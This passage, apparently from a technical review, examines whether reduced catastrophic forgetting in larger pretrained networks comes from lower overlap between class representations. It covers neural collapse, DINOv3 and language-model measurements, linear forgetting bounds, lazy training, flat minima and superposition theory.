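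The angles are approximate because real classes have some spread. A component shared by all ten classes would also raise the score. If that component were about one and a half times as long as each class's own part, the overlap would be 0.466 even with the class-specific parts at right angles. The score therefore doesn't show whether the class-specific parts are orthogonal.

The choice of classes in each pair also matters. When the researchers took the measurement, the network trained from scratch had never seen a labelled truck or dog, so nothing in its training had required it to represent trucks differently from automobiles, or dogs differently from cats. The pretrained network had already trained on thousands of categories, and Ramasesh and colleagues acknowledge that CIFAR-10 is very similar to parts of ImageNet-21k. Much of the gap between 0.907 and 0.466 may reflect whether a network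 had already learned to distinguish such classes.

### What could produce the decline with size

The five ResNets share a width multiplier, which suggests that they all have the same feature width. If they do, the lower chance level of wider layers can't explain the decline in these networks. Ramasesh and colleagues don't state the feature width, but the layer counts are consistent with a shared one. The number in each network's name is three times its number of blocks plus two, as in the standard ResNet-50, whose penultimate layer has 2,048 dimensions.

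The transformers get wider, so chance may contribute to their results, but probably not much. If each class effectively used ten directions, the chance level would fall by less than 0.03.

Depth is harder to rule out, because it increases with size in both families. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) found that class means gradually become orthogonal across the layers of a single network. A ResNet200 has far more layers before its penultimate layer than a ResNet26 does, so the larger network may just carry the same process further. But depth alone can't be enough, because the ResNets trained from scratch have the same range of depths and show no clear decline.

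The evidence also covers only ten classes, and classes are not separate abilities. The largest model tested is about an eightieth the size of the largest vision model discussed below. The result is a correlation, since size, accuracy and overlap changed together and no experiment changed the overlap while holding the other two fixed. Ramasesh and colleagues call the result "suggestive" of a partial explanation for the reduced forgetting.

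### Neural collapse

There is a rival reading, in which the decline has little to do with size as such. Image classifiers push their classes towards a particular arrangement if training goes on for long enough, and larger networks may simply get closer to it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, and kept going well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures. Four things happened in the last layer before the output:

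- The spread within each class shrank towards zero.
- The class means, after subtracting the average over all classes, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

They called this neural collapse. With *C* classes, the cosine between any two centred means tends to −1/(*C* − 1), so the means end up as far apart as *C* equally spaced vectors can be. The angle between them is about 96 degrees for ten classes and almost exactly 90 for a thousand.

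However, these angles are measured after centring. A fully collapsed network could still have a large component shared by all its classes, which would give it a high score on the uncentred measure that Ramasesh and colleagues used.

The simplest version of the rival interpretation also fits their results badly. The ResNets trained from scratch had 15,000 steps on Task A, thirty times as many as the pretrained networks, yet their overlap was higher at every size. Collapse also describes only the classes a network is training on, and each of the 25 pairs included a class absent from Task A. A network could therefore collapse its five Task A classes perfectly and still represent every truck the same way as the automobiles.

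A weaker form is more plausible. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k was a classification task, and the larger networks did it better, with accuracy rising from 27% to 48% across the transformers and from 38% to 45% across the ResNets. These networks were far from the stage at which collapse sets in, and 26,000 class means can't all be at equal angles in a layer with at most a couple of thousand dimensions. But training would still have pushed the labelled categories apart, and it had done so more fully in the larger networks. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze the pretrained transformers and trained only a new output layer on Task A, accuracy was 77% for the smallest and 95% for the largest, so the largest network's representations already separated these classes much better before any fine-tuning.

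If this is right, scale does reduce overlap, but only in networks trained to separate labelled classes. Two ways to test this are to look at larger classifiers and at networks trained without labels.

### Larger vision models

For classifiers, the evidence is thin and doesn't show a steady trend. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured signs of neural collapse in three pretrained transformers on ImageNet. Spread within classes fell steadily with size, from 0.546 to 0.468 on the score used. But the middle-sized model came closest to equal angles between classes, at a distance of 1.68, against 3.42 for the smallest model and 4.17 for the largest. A second table in the same preprint gives quite different distances (0.49 for the middle model, 0.56 for the smallest and 0.54 for the largest). The middle model is still closest there, but the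 smallest and largest swap places. Three models and two inconsistent sets of numbers are weak evidence, but neither table supports the idea that bigger classifiers always move closer to equal angles.

The closest thing to a replication at modern sizes is *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026), which studied DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, with up to 7 billion parameters. They ran the models, without fine-tuning, on ImageNet pictures from 1,000 classes. For each class, they found the class hardest to tell apart from it, which is the one whose mean lies in the direction along which the first class's own pictures vary most. They then computed the cosine between the two class means and averaged it over all classes.

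| DINOv3 model | Parameters | Width | Cosine with hardest rival | Spread relative to length of class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 21 million | 384 | 0.574 | 1.68 |
| S+ | 29 million | 384 | 0.555 | 1.60 |
| B | 86 million | 768 | 0.542 | 1.52 |
| L | 300 million | 1,024 | 0.447 | 1.39 |
| H+ | 840 million | 1,280 | 0.236 | 1.29 |
| 7B | 7 billion | 4,096 | 0.289 | 1.50 |

The angle between a class and its hardest rival grows from about 55 degrees in the smallest model to about 76 in the second largest, then drops to about 73 in the largest. Width can't be the main cause. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.05 at width 384 and 0.02 at width 4,096, so chance accounts for very little of the fall in cosine between classes. Also, the layer becomes three times wider from the second largest model to the largest, yet the cosine rises.

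This is evidence against the idea that only training on labels can produce the decline. DINOv3 was trained without class labels, and its representations are far from collapsed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, picture representations lie about one and a half times as far from their class mean as that mean lies from zero. With that much spread, even two pictures of the same class have an average cosine of only about 0.3. Near-orthogonality between individual pictures is therefore unremarkable in such a model, and the tight-cluster interpretation would describe the model poorly.

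However, the comparison with the earlier study is only rough. Avidan and colleagues report the overlap for one difficult pair per class, not the average over all pairs, and the hardest pair for a class may differ between models. They also measured frozen models, not models that had just learned a first task.

Their experiments raise a further doubt about how much overlap between class means matters. In the largest model, they rotated the spread of each class in a random direction around its mean, without moving the means. This raised the accuracy of a simple classifier, which assigns each picture to the class mean it best aligns with, from 85.5% to 100%. The errors had come from pictures varying towards rival classes, and the remaining overlap between the means did no measurable harm. Larger DINOv3 models also improved in this respect, with more of the variation within a class lying along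 its own mean and less along its rival's. Falling overlap between class means is thus only one of the changes that come with size, and perhaps not the one that matters most for accuracy.

### Words as classes

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. All the contexts that precede the word "dog" belong to one class, and their representations can be averaged to get a class mean. Researchers can therefore look for the same geometry outside vision, although these classes are still not tasks.

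In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They varied width from 64 to 1,024 dimensions and depth from 1 to 12 layers. Conditions were poor for neural collapse because the vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, far too many for equal angles in 1,024 dimensions, some tokens were much more common than others, and the same context can precede different words. Still, the spread within classes fell sharply with model size, and the average cosine between centred class means fell to a plateau of around 0.001.

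An average cosine of 0.001 tells us very little about whether the class representations are close to orthogonal. For centred class means of equal length, the average cosine over all pairs is −1/(*C* − 1) however they are arranged. For example, if five of ten classes sit at one point and the other five at the opposite point, every pair is perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed, yet the average cosine is −1/9, the same as when the ten are equally spaced.

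Wu and Papyan also report that the cosines vary more from pair to pair in larger models, and suggest that the interference becomes concentrated in some pairs of tokens. That may be so, but they measure variation by dividing the standard deviation by the average. This ratio would rise as the average fell towards zero, even if the spread of the cosines stayed the same.

A third measure, based on the distances between class means, is more informative because it gives extra weight to the closest pairs and so would reveal bunching. Larger models spread their token classes more evenly by this measure, and the improvement was more consistent than for the cosines. When Wu and Papyan trained 21 networks that differed only in the order of their training data, the measure accounted for about half of the variation in how well the networks predicted new text. So an even spread of classes partly reflects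 how well a model has learned, not only its size.

Overlap seems to decline modestly in larger language models. Avidan and colleagues applied their hardest-rival measurement to the Qwen3 family, using 320 common words from TinyStories as the classes and the layer in each model that separated them best. From 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average cosine fell from 0.576 to 0.503, or from about 55 degrees to about 60. The relative spread within classes rose slightly, from 1.98 to 2.20, so tighter clusters can't explain the larger models' better accuracy on these words.

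## Whether lower overlap explains reduced forgetting

Larger pretrained vision networks forget less, and their representations of different classes overlap less. To connect the two findings, Ramasesh and colleagues used a calculation from *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which shows that orthogonal features completely prevent forgetting in a simplified network. The calculation is correct, but ordinary networks don't satisfy its main assumption, and even when the assumption holds, lower overlap doesn't always mean less forgetting.

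### The calculation for a linear readout

Suppose a network has finished training on Task A, and from then on only its output weights change. Each input *x* then has a fixed vector of features **g**(*x*), its activations at the penultimate layer, and the output is

*f*(*x*) = **θ** · **g**(*x*)

where **θ** is the vector of output weights. Now take one step of gradient descent on a Task B input *x′*. Let *e* be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on *x′*. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to **θ** is *e* **g**(*x′*), so with a learning rate of η the weights change by

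Δ**θ** = −η *e* **g**(*x′*)

The output on a Task A input *x* therefore changes by

Δ*f*(*x*) = Δ**θ** · **g**(*x*) = −η *e* (**g**(*x′*) · **g**(*x*))

The change is proportional to the inner product of the two feature vectors. If the inner product is zero, the step does not change the output on *x*. A step on many Task B inputs adds up terms of this kind. Because the features are fixed, inner products that start at zero stay at zero, and no amount of training on Task B changes the Task A predictions.

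Ramasesh and colleagues turned this into an upper limit. The change in one step is at most η times the length of the vector of inner products between *x* and the Task B inputs, times the length of the vector of derivatives. Squaring the first length and summing over all the Task A inputs gives the numerator of the trace overlap. But the trace overlap divides by the size of the features, and the limit on forgetting does not, so two networks with the same trace overlap can forget different amounts at the same learning rate if one has longer feature vectors.

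They also tested the calculation by setting the overlap directly. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to tell cars from planes, froze its features, and then trained the output weights to tell cats from horses. Before this second training, they rotated the cat and horse features by an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The rotation swapped the directions in which the car and plane features were strongest with those in which they were weakest, so little overlap remained at 90 degrees. With a large rotation, the network forgot much less about cars and planes.

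The output weights moved steadily away from their Task A values whether or not the network forgot. The direction of the change protected Task A, since both tasks used the same output weights throughout. This counts against interpreting orthogonality as separate storage. However, the experiment provides limited evidence about forgetting in general, because the result follows from the algebra when the features are frozen.

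Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary training. Networks learned to tell airplanes from automobiles and then deer from dogs, with every layer free to change. In some runs, the first task had a third category, "other", of random pictures from the remaining CIFAR-10 classes, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently. In those runs, the two tasks overlapped less and the networks forgot less, in all three architectures tested. The extra pictures may also have improved the features in other ways, so lower overlap is a likely cause of the reduced forgetting but not the only possible one.

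### Why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity

If overlap causes forgetting, similar tasks should interfere most. Ramasesh and colleagues found that they only sometimes do. They trained a ResNet-50 on ten classes of ImageNet animals, ten classes of artifacts, or ten of each, and then on ten new classes of one kind. The table shows how much performance on the first task dropped, in percentage points.

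| First task | Second task | Loss on animals | Loss on artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Animals | 8.9 ± 2.6 | |
| Animals | Artifacts | 18.3 ± 4.8 | |
| Artifacts | Artifacts | | 28.8 ± 1.9 |
| Artifacts | Animals | | 37.2 ± 2.9 |
| Both | Animals | 17.5 ± 1.9 | 15.3 ± 2.3 |
| Both | Artifacts | 20.6 ± 3.1 | 23.3 ± 2.9 |

When the first task had only one kind of class, a similar second task caused less forgetting. When the first task had both kinds, forgetting was slightly greater for the classes similar to the second task, although the differences of two or three points are about as large as the uncertainties. The same reversal appeared on CIFAR-10.

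Their explanation is that forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap. After training on one kind of class, any task learned second overlaps heavily with the first, and a slightly less similar one causes more forgetting because its overlap is closer to intermediate. Training on both kinds reduces the overlap between them, so the dissimilar task's overlap with the first falls below the level where forgetting is worst.

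A linear example shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose that a single set of output weights **w**, of length 1, gives the right answers on both tasks, and that each task has one input. Their feature vectors, **a** and **b**, also have length 1, and the cosine between them is *c*. The output weights start at zero. Training on **a** moves them along **a** until that answer is right, and what remains to be learned is a vector **r** orthogonal to **a**. Training on **b** then adds (**b** · **r**) **b** to the weights, which changes the answer on **a** by *c* (**b** · **r**). Since **r** is orthogonal to **a** and no longer than 1, **b** · **r** can't exceed √(1 − *c*²) in size. The squared error on Task A is therefore at most

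*c*² (1 − *c*²)

This is zero when the tasks are orthogonal, because training on **b** can't affect the answer on **a**. It is also zero when they are identical, because training on **b** has nothing left to correct. It reaches its maximum, 0.25, when the angle between the tasks is 45 degrees.

For two tight clusters, *c*² is also the trace overlap. The ResNet101 trained from scratch had an average overlap of 0.907, for which the formula gives 0.08. The pretrained one had an overlap of 0.466, which gives 0.25, almost the maximum. By this formula the pretrained network could forget three times as much, yet in the experiments the pretrained networks forgot far less. The example is much too simple to predict how a ResNet will behave, and it gives only a worst case. Still, it suggests that a fall in overlap from 0.9 to about 0.5 is not in itself a reason to expect less forgetting, although a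 further fall below 0.5 would be.

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the peak in forgetting by using blends of the two tasks' pictures and labels, in varying proportions, as the second task. Overlap rose steadily as the blend became more like the first task. According to the plot's caption, forgetting was worst when the blend was 10 to 20% first-task data, although the formula in the text reverses the proportions.

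High overlap is harmless only if the tasks require compatible answers. If the second task had given **b** the opposite label from **a**, the damage would have kept growing up to *c* = 1. Many abilities, such as adding and comparing numbers, have compatible requirements. Practice at one could then improve the representation that the other depends on, and a network that made the two tasks orthogonal would lose that benefit.

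### When every layer learns

In an ordinary network, the output weights are only a small part of what changes. *The Importance of Being Lazy* gives a version of the calculation for a network in which all the layers learn, using squared error and very small steps. Each pair of a Task A input *x* and a Task B input *x′* contributes to forgetting at a rate of

−(error on *x*) × *K*(*x*, *x′*) × (error on *x′*)

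where an error is the target minus the output. *K* is the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the two inputs' gradients with respect to all the weights. It is a sum over layers, and each layer's term is the overlap between the activations entering the layer multiplied by the overlap between the gradients arriving from above.

Orthogonal activations at the penultimate layer remove only the output layer's term from this sum, so the earlier layers can still interfere. Conversely, heavily overlapping activations cause no interference in a layer where the gradients are orthogonal. Measuring activations at one layer therefore leaves out much of what determines forgetting.

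*K* also changes during training. Ramasesh and colleagues compared the directions occupied by the network's representations of first-task pictures before and after training on the second task. In the later layers, these representations ended up closer to the second task's subspace than to their original one. The scaling study measured overlap just before Task B training began, so it may not have stayed low.

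A network can also forget less without making its tasks more orthogonal. Replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training data, reduced forgetting and made the two tasks more orthogonal in the later layers. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, which penalise changes to weights that mattered for the old task, reduced forgetting too, but led the tasks to share features in those layers.

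Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far this kind of linear reasoning holds in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each fact a model should keep, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. They made small changes to the weights, measured how the margins responded, and used the results to predict the effects of other small changes. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.974 or higher.

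Even so, five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the linear model. They did obtain a reliable limit on the probability of forgetting for facts whose sensitivity to weight changes varied little during training compared with their margin, and it held in all 112 test conditions. The linear argument can thus be trusted for some facts over a short run, but a good fit at the start is weak evidence that it will hold throughout fine-tuning.

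### The objection about separate output heads

In the main vision experiments, each task had its own output layer, or head, and the network used the correct task's head at test time. This makes the problem easier, because a system that is told which task each picture comes from could avoid forgetting entirely by saving a copy of the network after each task and using the matching copy.

Separate heads also weaken the link between feature overlap and forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues extended the linear calculation to a network with an extra trainable layer between the frozen features and the heads. In that network, the change in a Task A output is proportional to the feature overlap multiplied by the overlap between the two heads, so even tasks with identical features would not interfere if their heads were orthogonal. They also found that training a new head for up to five epochs before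 training the rest of the network reduced forgetting without noticeably hurting performance on the new task. Some of the forgetting in such experiments therefore comes from attaching an untrained head.

Separate heads do not fully explain why larger networks forgot less. In the scaling study, Ramasesh and colleagues also tested networks with a single head and no information about the task. They trained the networks to sort pictures into five broad categories, then replaced the kind of object in each category while keeping the labels the same. For example, oranges replaced apples, and televisions replaced lamps. Pretraining and scale again reduced forgetting, in both transformers and ResNets.

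But this experiment gives little support to the orthogonality explanation. Apples and oranges share the label "fruits and vegetables", so a network that represents them alike needs to change less and forgets less. The reduced forgetting may well come from high overlap between the matching classes. The overlap measurements came from the split CIFAR-10 experiment, which used separate heads, rather than this one. The single-head experiment also didn't require the network to choose between old and new categories, which is a harder problem for a system that keeps learning.

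### Does width itself reduce forgetting?

There is a theoretical case that lower overlap explains reduced forgetting. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Goldfarb and Hand (2022) and Lin and colleagues (2023) proved that overparameterisation, which means having more parameters than are needed to fit the data, reduces forgetting in linear regression. Goldfarb and Hand also tested neural networks on permuted MNIST, in which every task has the same handwritten digits but shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. In *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, they report that extra parameters improved performance about as much as leading algorithms designed to prevent forgetting.

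The two-input example above suggests why. If **a** and **b** point in unrelated directions in a layer of width *P*, then *c*² averages 1/*P*, and the worst-case forgetting shrinks at about the same rate. Shuffling the pixels makes the tasks nearly unrelated by design. Dogs and cats are related at any network width, so widening alone won't push *c*² towards zero for them. The example also keeps the features fixed, as does much of the theory, including the 2022 work on linear regression by Evron and colleagues.

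*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes a similar argument about facts in language models. A model forgets a fact when interference from new facts exceeds the old fact's margin. The random part of this interference has a variance of at most a constant times 1/*d*, where *d* is the dimension of the representation. If the margins and the other terms in the formula stay the same, larger models should forget fewer facts. The argument treats the interference as normally distributed, which the paper calls a heuristic step.

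Experiments on width have given conflicting results. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) found that wider networks forgot surprisingly less. They considered several explanations, including more orthogonal gradients, sparser activity and smaller changes to the features during training. Ramasesh and colleagues, however, varied the widths of three kinds of image network, changing the number of parameters roughly tenfold. The wider networks learned each task better but forgot about as much as the narrow ones. Wenger and colleagues (2023) then found that the benefit reported by Mirzadeh and colleagues disappeared with longer training.

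*The Importance of Being Lazy*, by Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile these results. Training is "lazy" if the hidden features barely move from their starting values, and "rich" if they change substantially. Whether a wider network is lazier depends on how its learning rate and output scale vary with width. Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets on split CIFAR-10 under two such scaling schemes. Forgetting fell with width under the scheme that makes wide networks lazier, but hardly fell under the one that keeps the amount of feature change the same at every width.

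They then varied laziness directly with a setting that runs from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Up to a threshold, the features changed little and the networks forgot little. Beyond it, both rose sharply and extra width no longer helped. However, very lazy networks learn each new task less well, and average performance was best at a setting of about 0.1, whatever the width. On this account, Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a benefit from width because their wide networks were lazy, and longer training removed it by letting the features change.

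In the linear calculation, low forgetting depends on both lazy training, which keeps the features nearly fixed, and low overlap, which means small inner products between them. A network whose features are orthogonal before Task B can still forget if training on Task B changes those features.

Graldi and colleagues also found that rich training did not have its usual drawback when each task contained many classes. The features learned on the first task were useful for the later ones and hardly changed again, which they call a "pretraining effect". Width then reliably reduced forgetting. This could explain why Ramasesh and colleagues saw a benefit from scale only in pretrained networks. Larger pretrained networks may start Task B with better features and need to change them less. Tracking how much the features change during Task B, in the same networks whose overlap was measured, would help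 distinguish this explanation from the orthogonality one.

Larger models sometimes forget less even without pretraining. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot-control models of four sizes from scratch. The forgetting score fell from 0.11 in the smallest to −0.05 in the largest. A negative score means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks. The models also differed in their type of vision component, and the paper calls the comparison an initial investigation.

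### Flat minima

Mehta and colleagues proposed that pretraining might also help by leading networks to flatter minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change raises the loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly. Training on Task B moves the weights away from Task A's minimum, and the same movement lowers accuracy on Task A less if that minimum is flat.

With frozen features, flatness and overlap are parts of a single formula. Suppose the network fits Task A perfectly and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the inputs. If Task B training changes the output weights by **δ**, the loss on Task A rises by

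½ **δ**ᵀ M_A **δ**

where M_A is Task A's second-moment matrix, the same one that appears in the trace overlap. Here it also describes the curvature of the loss. If the errors on the Task B inputs are independent, average zero and have variance *s*², one step of gradient descent raises the Task A loss on average by

½ η² *s*² Tr(M_A M_B) = ½ η² *s*² × S_AB × √( Tr(M_A²) × Tr(M_B²) )

S_AB is the trace overlap. The square root contains Tr(M_A²), which is smaller at a flatter minimum. A network can therefore forget less because Task B pushes its weights in directions that matter less to Task A, or because Task A's loss is less sensitive overall. The trace overlap divides out this overall sensitivity, so comparing it across model sizes can't show whether flatness also changed.

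Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence that flatness reduces forgetting. They pretrained 6-million-parameter language models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them until all had the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less English. Earlier work had linked high learning rates in pretraining to flatter minima, but a high learning rate could affect the representations in other ways, including how much they overlap.

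### Do larger language models forget less?

In an early study, Luo and colleagues (2023) found the opposite when they fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises their result as forgetting that gets worse with scale, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Such comparisons depend on how researchers score forgetting. A model that starts with a higher score can lose more points, so Graldi and colleagues measured the drop relative to each network's starting accuracy.

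Marek and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and found that the larger ones forgot less. They attribute this to spare capacity. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a model that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn anything new. Consistent with this, forgetting increased when they pretrained models of the same size for longer. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without getting worse at English.

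In vision, by contrast, Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining always reduced forgetting. Their networks may have had more spare capacity. Marek and colleagues also found that replay affected forgetting much more than model size did. They penalised changes in the model's predictions on its earlier training data, or on text the model had generated, and this removed most of the forgetting at every size. Their comparisons across sizes used small models pretrained for the purpose, so they don't establish what happens at the sizes in common use.

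*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studied forgetting at a more practical scale, in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each model on legal and medical material and measured changes in knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and instruction following. Forgetting differed between families but had no consistent relation to size. The choice of test also matters, because after legal training the largest model's score on a knowledge benchmark rose by 0.4% while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

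This comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The models came from different families with different training histories, and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model activates only some of its components for each token, while the others use all of theirs. Thede and colleagues also used one fixed training setup, which may have suited some sizes better than others, whereas the vision study compared the best trade-offs each network could reach over several learning rates. Still, any benefit of scale was too weak or too variable to stand out among models that people use.

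A drop in a language model's score may not mean that it has lost the ability being tested. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some of its rules removed. The models soon stopped producing what the removed rules allowed, but their internal representations of the old structure deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Two models could therefore show the same drop in score when only one had lost the representations behind it. Anyone who explains reduced forgetting by lower overlap has to specify whether they mean forgetting in behaviour or in representations, and the studies of model size described here mostly measured behaviour.

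## How greater width could reduce overlap

The larger vision transformers in the scaling study were also wider, and in a wide layer unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal by chance. Training could add to this effect. If a network represents more things than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap, and a wider network has more room to spread them out. A narrow network may also fail to retain rare skills, because training on common ones keeps overwriting them. Theory and some evidence from language models support each of these two training mechanisms, but neither theory implies that the representations of whole classes or tasks become more orthogonal.

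### When features share dimensions

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as fur or the past tense, that a network represents as a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network that compresses a list of *n* feature values, **x**, into *m* hidden numbers and then tries to recover the list:

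**h** = W**x**

**x′** = relu(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and training reduces the squared difference between **x′** and **x**. Such a model is useful because its features are known. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition can't be measured exactly in a real network, because nobody has the true list of its features.

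The simplest example has two features and one hidden number. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and leave out the bias **b**. If the network uses its hidden number only for the first feature, it recovers that feature perfectly and always misses the second, for an average squared error of *p*. Or it could give the two features opposite directions, so that *h* = *x₁* − *x₂*, and read them out as relu(*h*) and relu(−*h*). This recovers both values exactly unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network misses both, for an average squared error of 2*p*².

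Sharing is better when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. The two features have a cosine of −1, which is as far from orthogonal as possible, but they rarely interfere because they rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity, which is how often features are absent. When features were usually present, a model of width 2 represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became sparser, the model represented more of them, with some interference between them. In a replication, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports 16 or 17 features represented in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20. In the 5-dimensional model, the average cosine between features, ignoring sign, was 0.33, slightly below the 0.375 expected for random directions.

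### Wider toy models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar model to study the effect of increasing width. Their inputs had up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and the hidden layer had between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition separately from the data by changing a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes their lengths towards 1.

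With weak superposition, the model represents roughly the *m* most frequent features and drops the others. The loss then comes from the dropped features, and how fast it falls as width grows depends on how common those features are. For example, if a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.2, the theory predicts that doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%.

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Doubling the width roughly halves the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to 1/*m*^α, where *m* is the width, and found α between 0.89 and 1.01 for three quite different distributions of feature frequency. At the same width, models with more superposition had lower loss, so a network that kept its features strictly orthogonal would have done worse.

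The explanation is geometric. Suppose there are ν feature vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with ν larger than *m*. Their largest overlap, ignoring sign, must be at least

κ = √( (ν − *m*) / (*m*(ν − 1)) )

which is close to 1/√*m* when ν is much larger than *m*. When only one feature is present, it adds an error to each of the other outputs that depends on their squared overlap, so the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*.

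The average squared overlap also has a minimum, which makes it a poor test of whether training has separated the features. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix V. The sum of the squared inner products over all ν² pairs equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of VᵀV. There are *m* eigenvalues and they add up to ν, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at ν²/*m*. After removing the ν pairs that match a vector with itself, the average is at least

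(ν²/*m* − ν) / (ν(ν − 1)) = (ν − *m*) / (*m*(ν − 1)) = κ²

Random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. For 50,000 features in 768 dimensions, this is 0.00130, and the lowest possible average is 0.00128, so training could bring the average at most about 1.5% below chance. The average would therefore fall as 1/*m* whether the directions were random or arranged to overlap as little as possible.

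Training can still make the overlaps more even. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps between well-represented features in their trained models usually varied much less than those between random vectors, especially when all features were about equally common. The average overlap was about the same, so the models had learned to avoid the large overlaps that a random arrangement would contain. When feature frequencies were very uneven, the overlaps varied more than those between random vectors, probably because the most common features took up more room.

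Greater width did not always reduce overlap among rare features. At width *m*, at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 features can all have equally small overlaps, which is 55 at width 10 and 5,050 at width 100. In models with more features than this, the rarer ones overlapped more, and some had squared overlaps near 1 that barely fell with width.

### The output layers of language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its weight vector in the output layer as the feature's direction. Every token had a non-zero weight vector, and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

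The average squared overlap between the weight vectors roughly followed 1/*m*. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* calls the match exact, but Liu and colleagues call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line. Because random vectors would give the same trend, the result mainly shows that the token vectors are spread widely, not that larger models have learned to separate them better. Comparing the variance with what chance would produce, as was done for the toy models, would be more informative.

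For the loss, they fitted

L = *C*/*m*^α + *L₀*

with the same *C* and α for all the models, but a separate constant *L₀* for each combination of model family and text collection. There were four families and four collections, so the fit had 18 parameters. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, which is near the predicted value of 1 but lower than it by about twice the stated uncertainty. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, another family of language models, from published results.

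A matching exponent doesn't show that overlap causes the loss. The wider models were also generally deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should depend on depth. They argue that the width and depth parts would fall at a similar rate in a well-proportioned model, but they don't know the formula for the depth part. They also cite a different theory in which loss falls as 1/*m* because a wider network averages out more noise, though they think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

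The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is similarly cautious. It treats the measurements as support for one interpretation of the output layer, and proposes testing whether interference also predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. Liu and colleagues varied feature statistics and the amount of superposition, but only in their toy models.

### From features to classes

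Even if width does reduce the overlap between features, classes can still overlap because they share features. Suppose a network represents a cat as **f** + **c** and a dog as **f** + **d**, where **f** stands for fur and **c** and **d** are features that only cats or only dogs have. All three vectors have length 1. If every pair of them has an inner product of ε, the cosine between the cat and the dog is

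(1 + 3ε) / (2 + 2ε)

At width 256, the typical overlap between unrelated features is about 1/16, or 0.06, which gives a cosine of 0.56. At width 768, the overlap is about 0.04 and the cosine is 0.54. With perfectly orthogonal features, the cosine would still be 0.5. This example probably overstates the benefit of width because it assumes that all three small overlaps are positive, when in practice many would cancel.

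Changing which features the network represents could affect overlap much more. If a larger network represented two features specific to cats and two specific to dogs, all orthogonal, the cosine would fall from 0.5 to 1/3. If it instead learned another feature that both animals have, such as whiskers, the cosine would rise to 2/3. A theory of overlap between classes therefore needs to predict which features a larger network adds.

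Nor can width explain why overlap also fell with size among the pretrained ResNets, which appear to share a feature width.

### Competition for capacity

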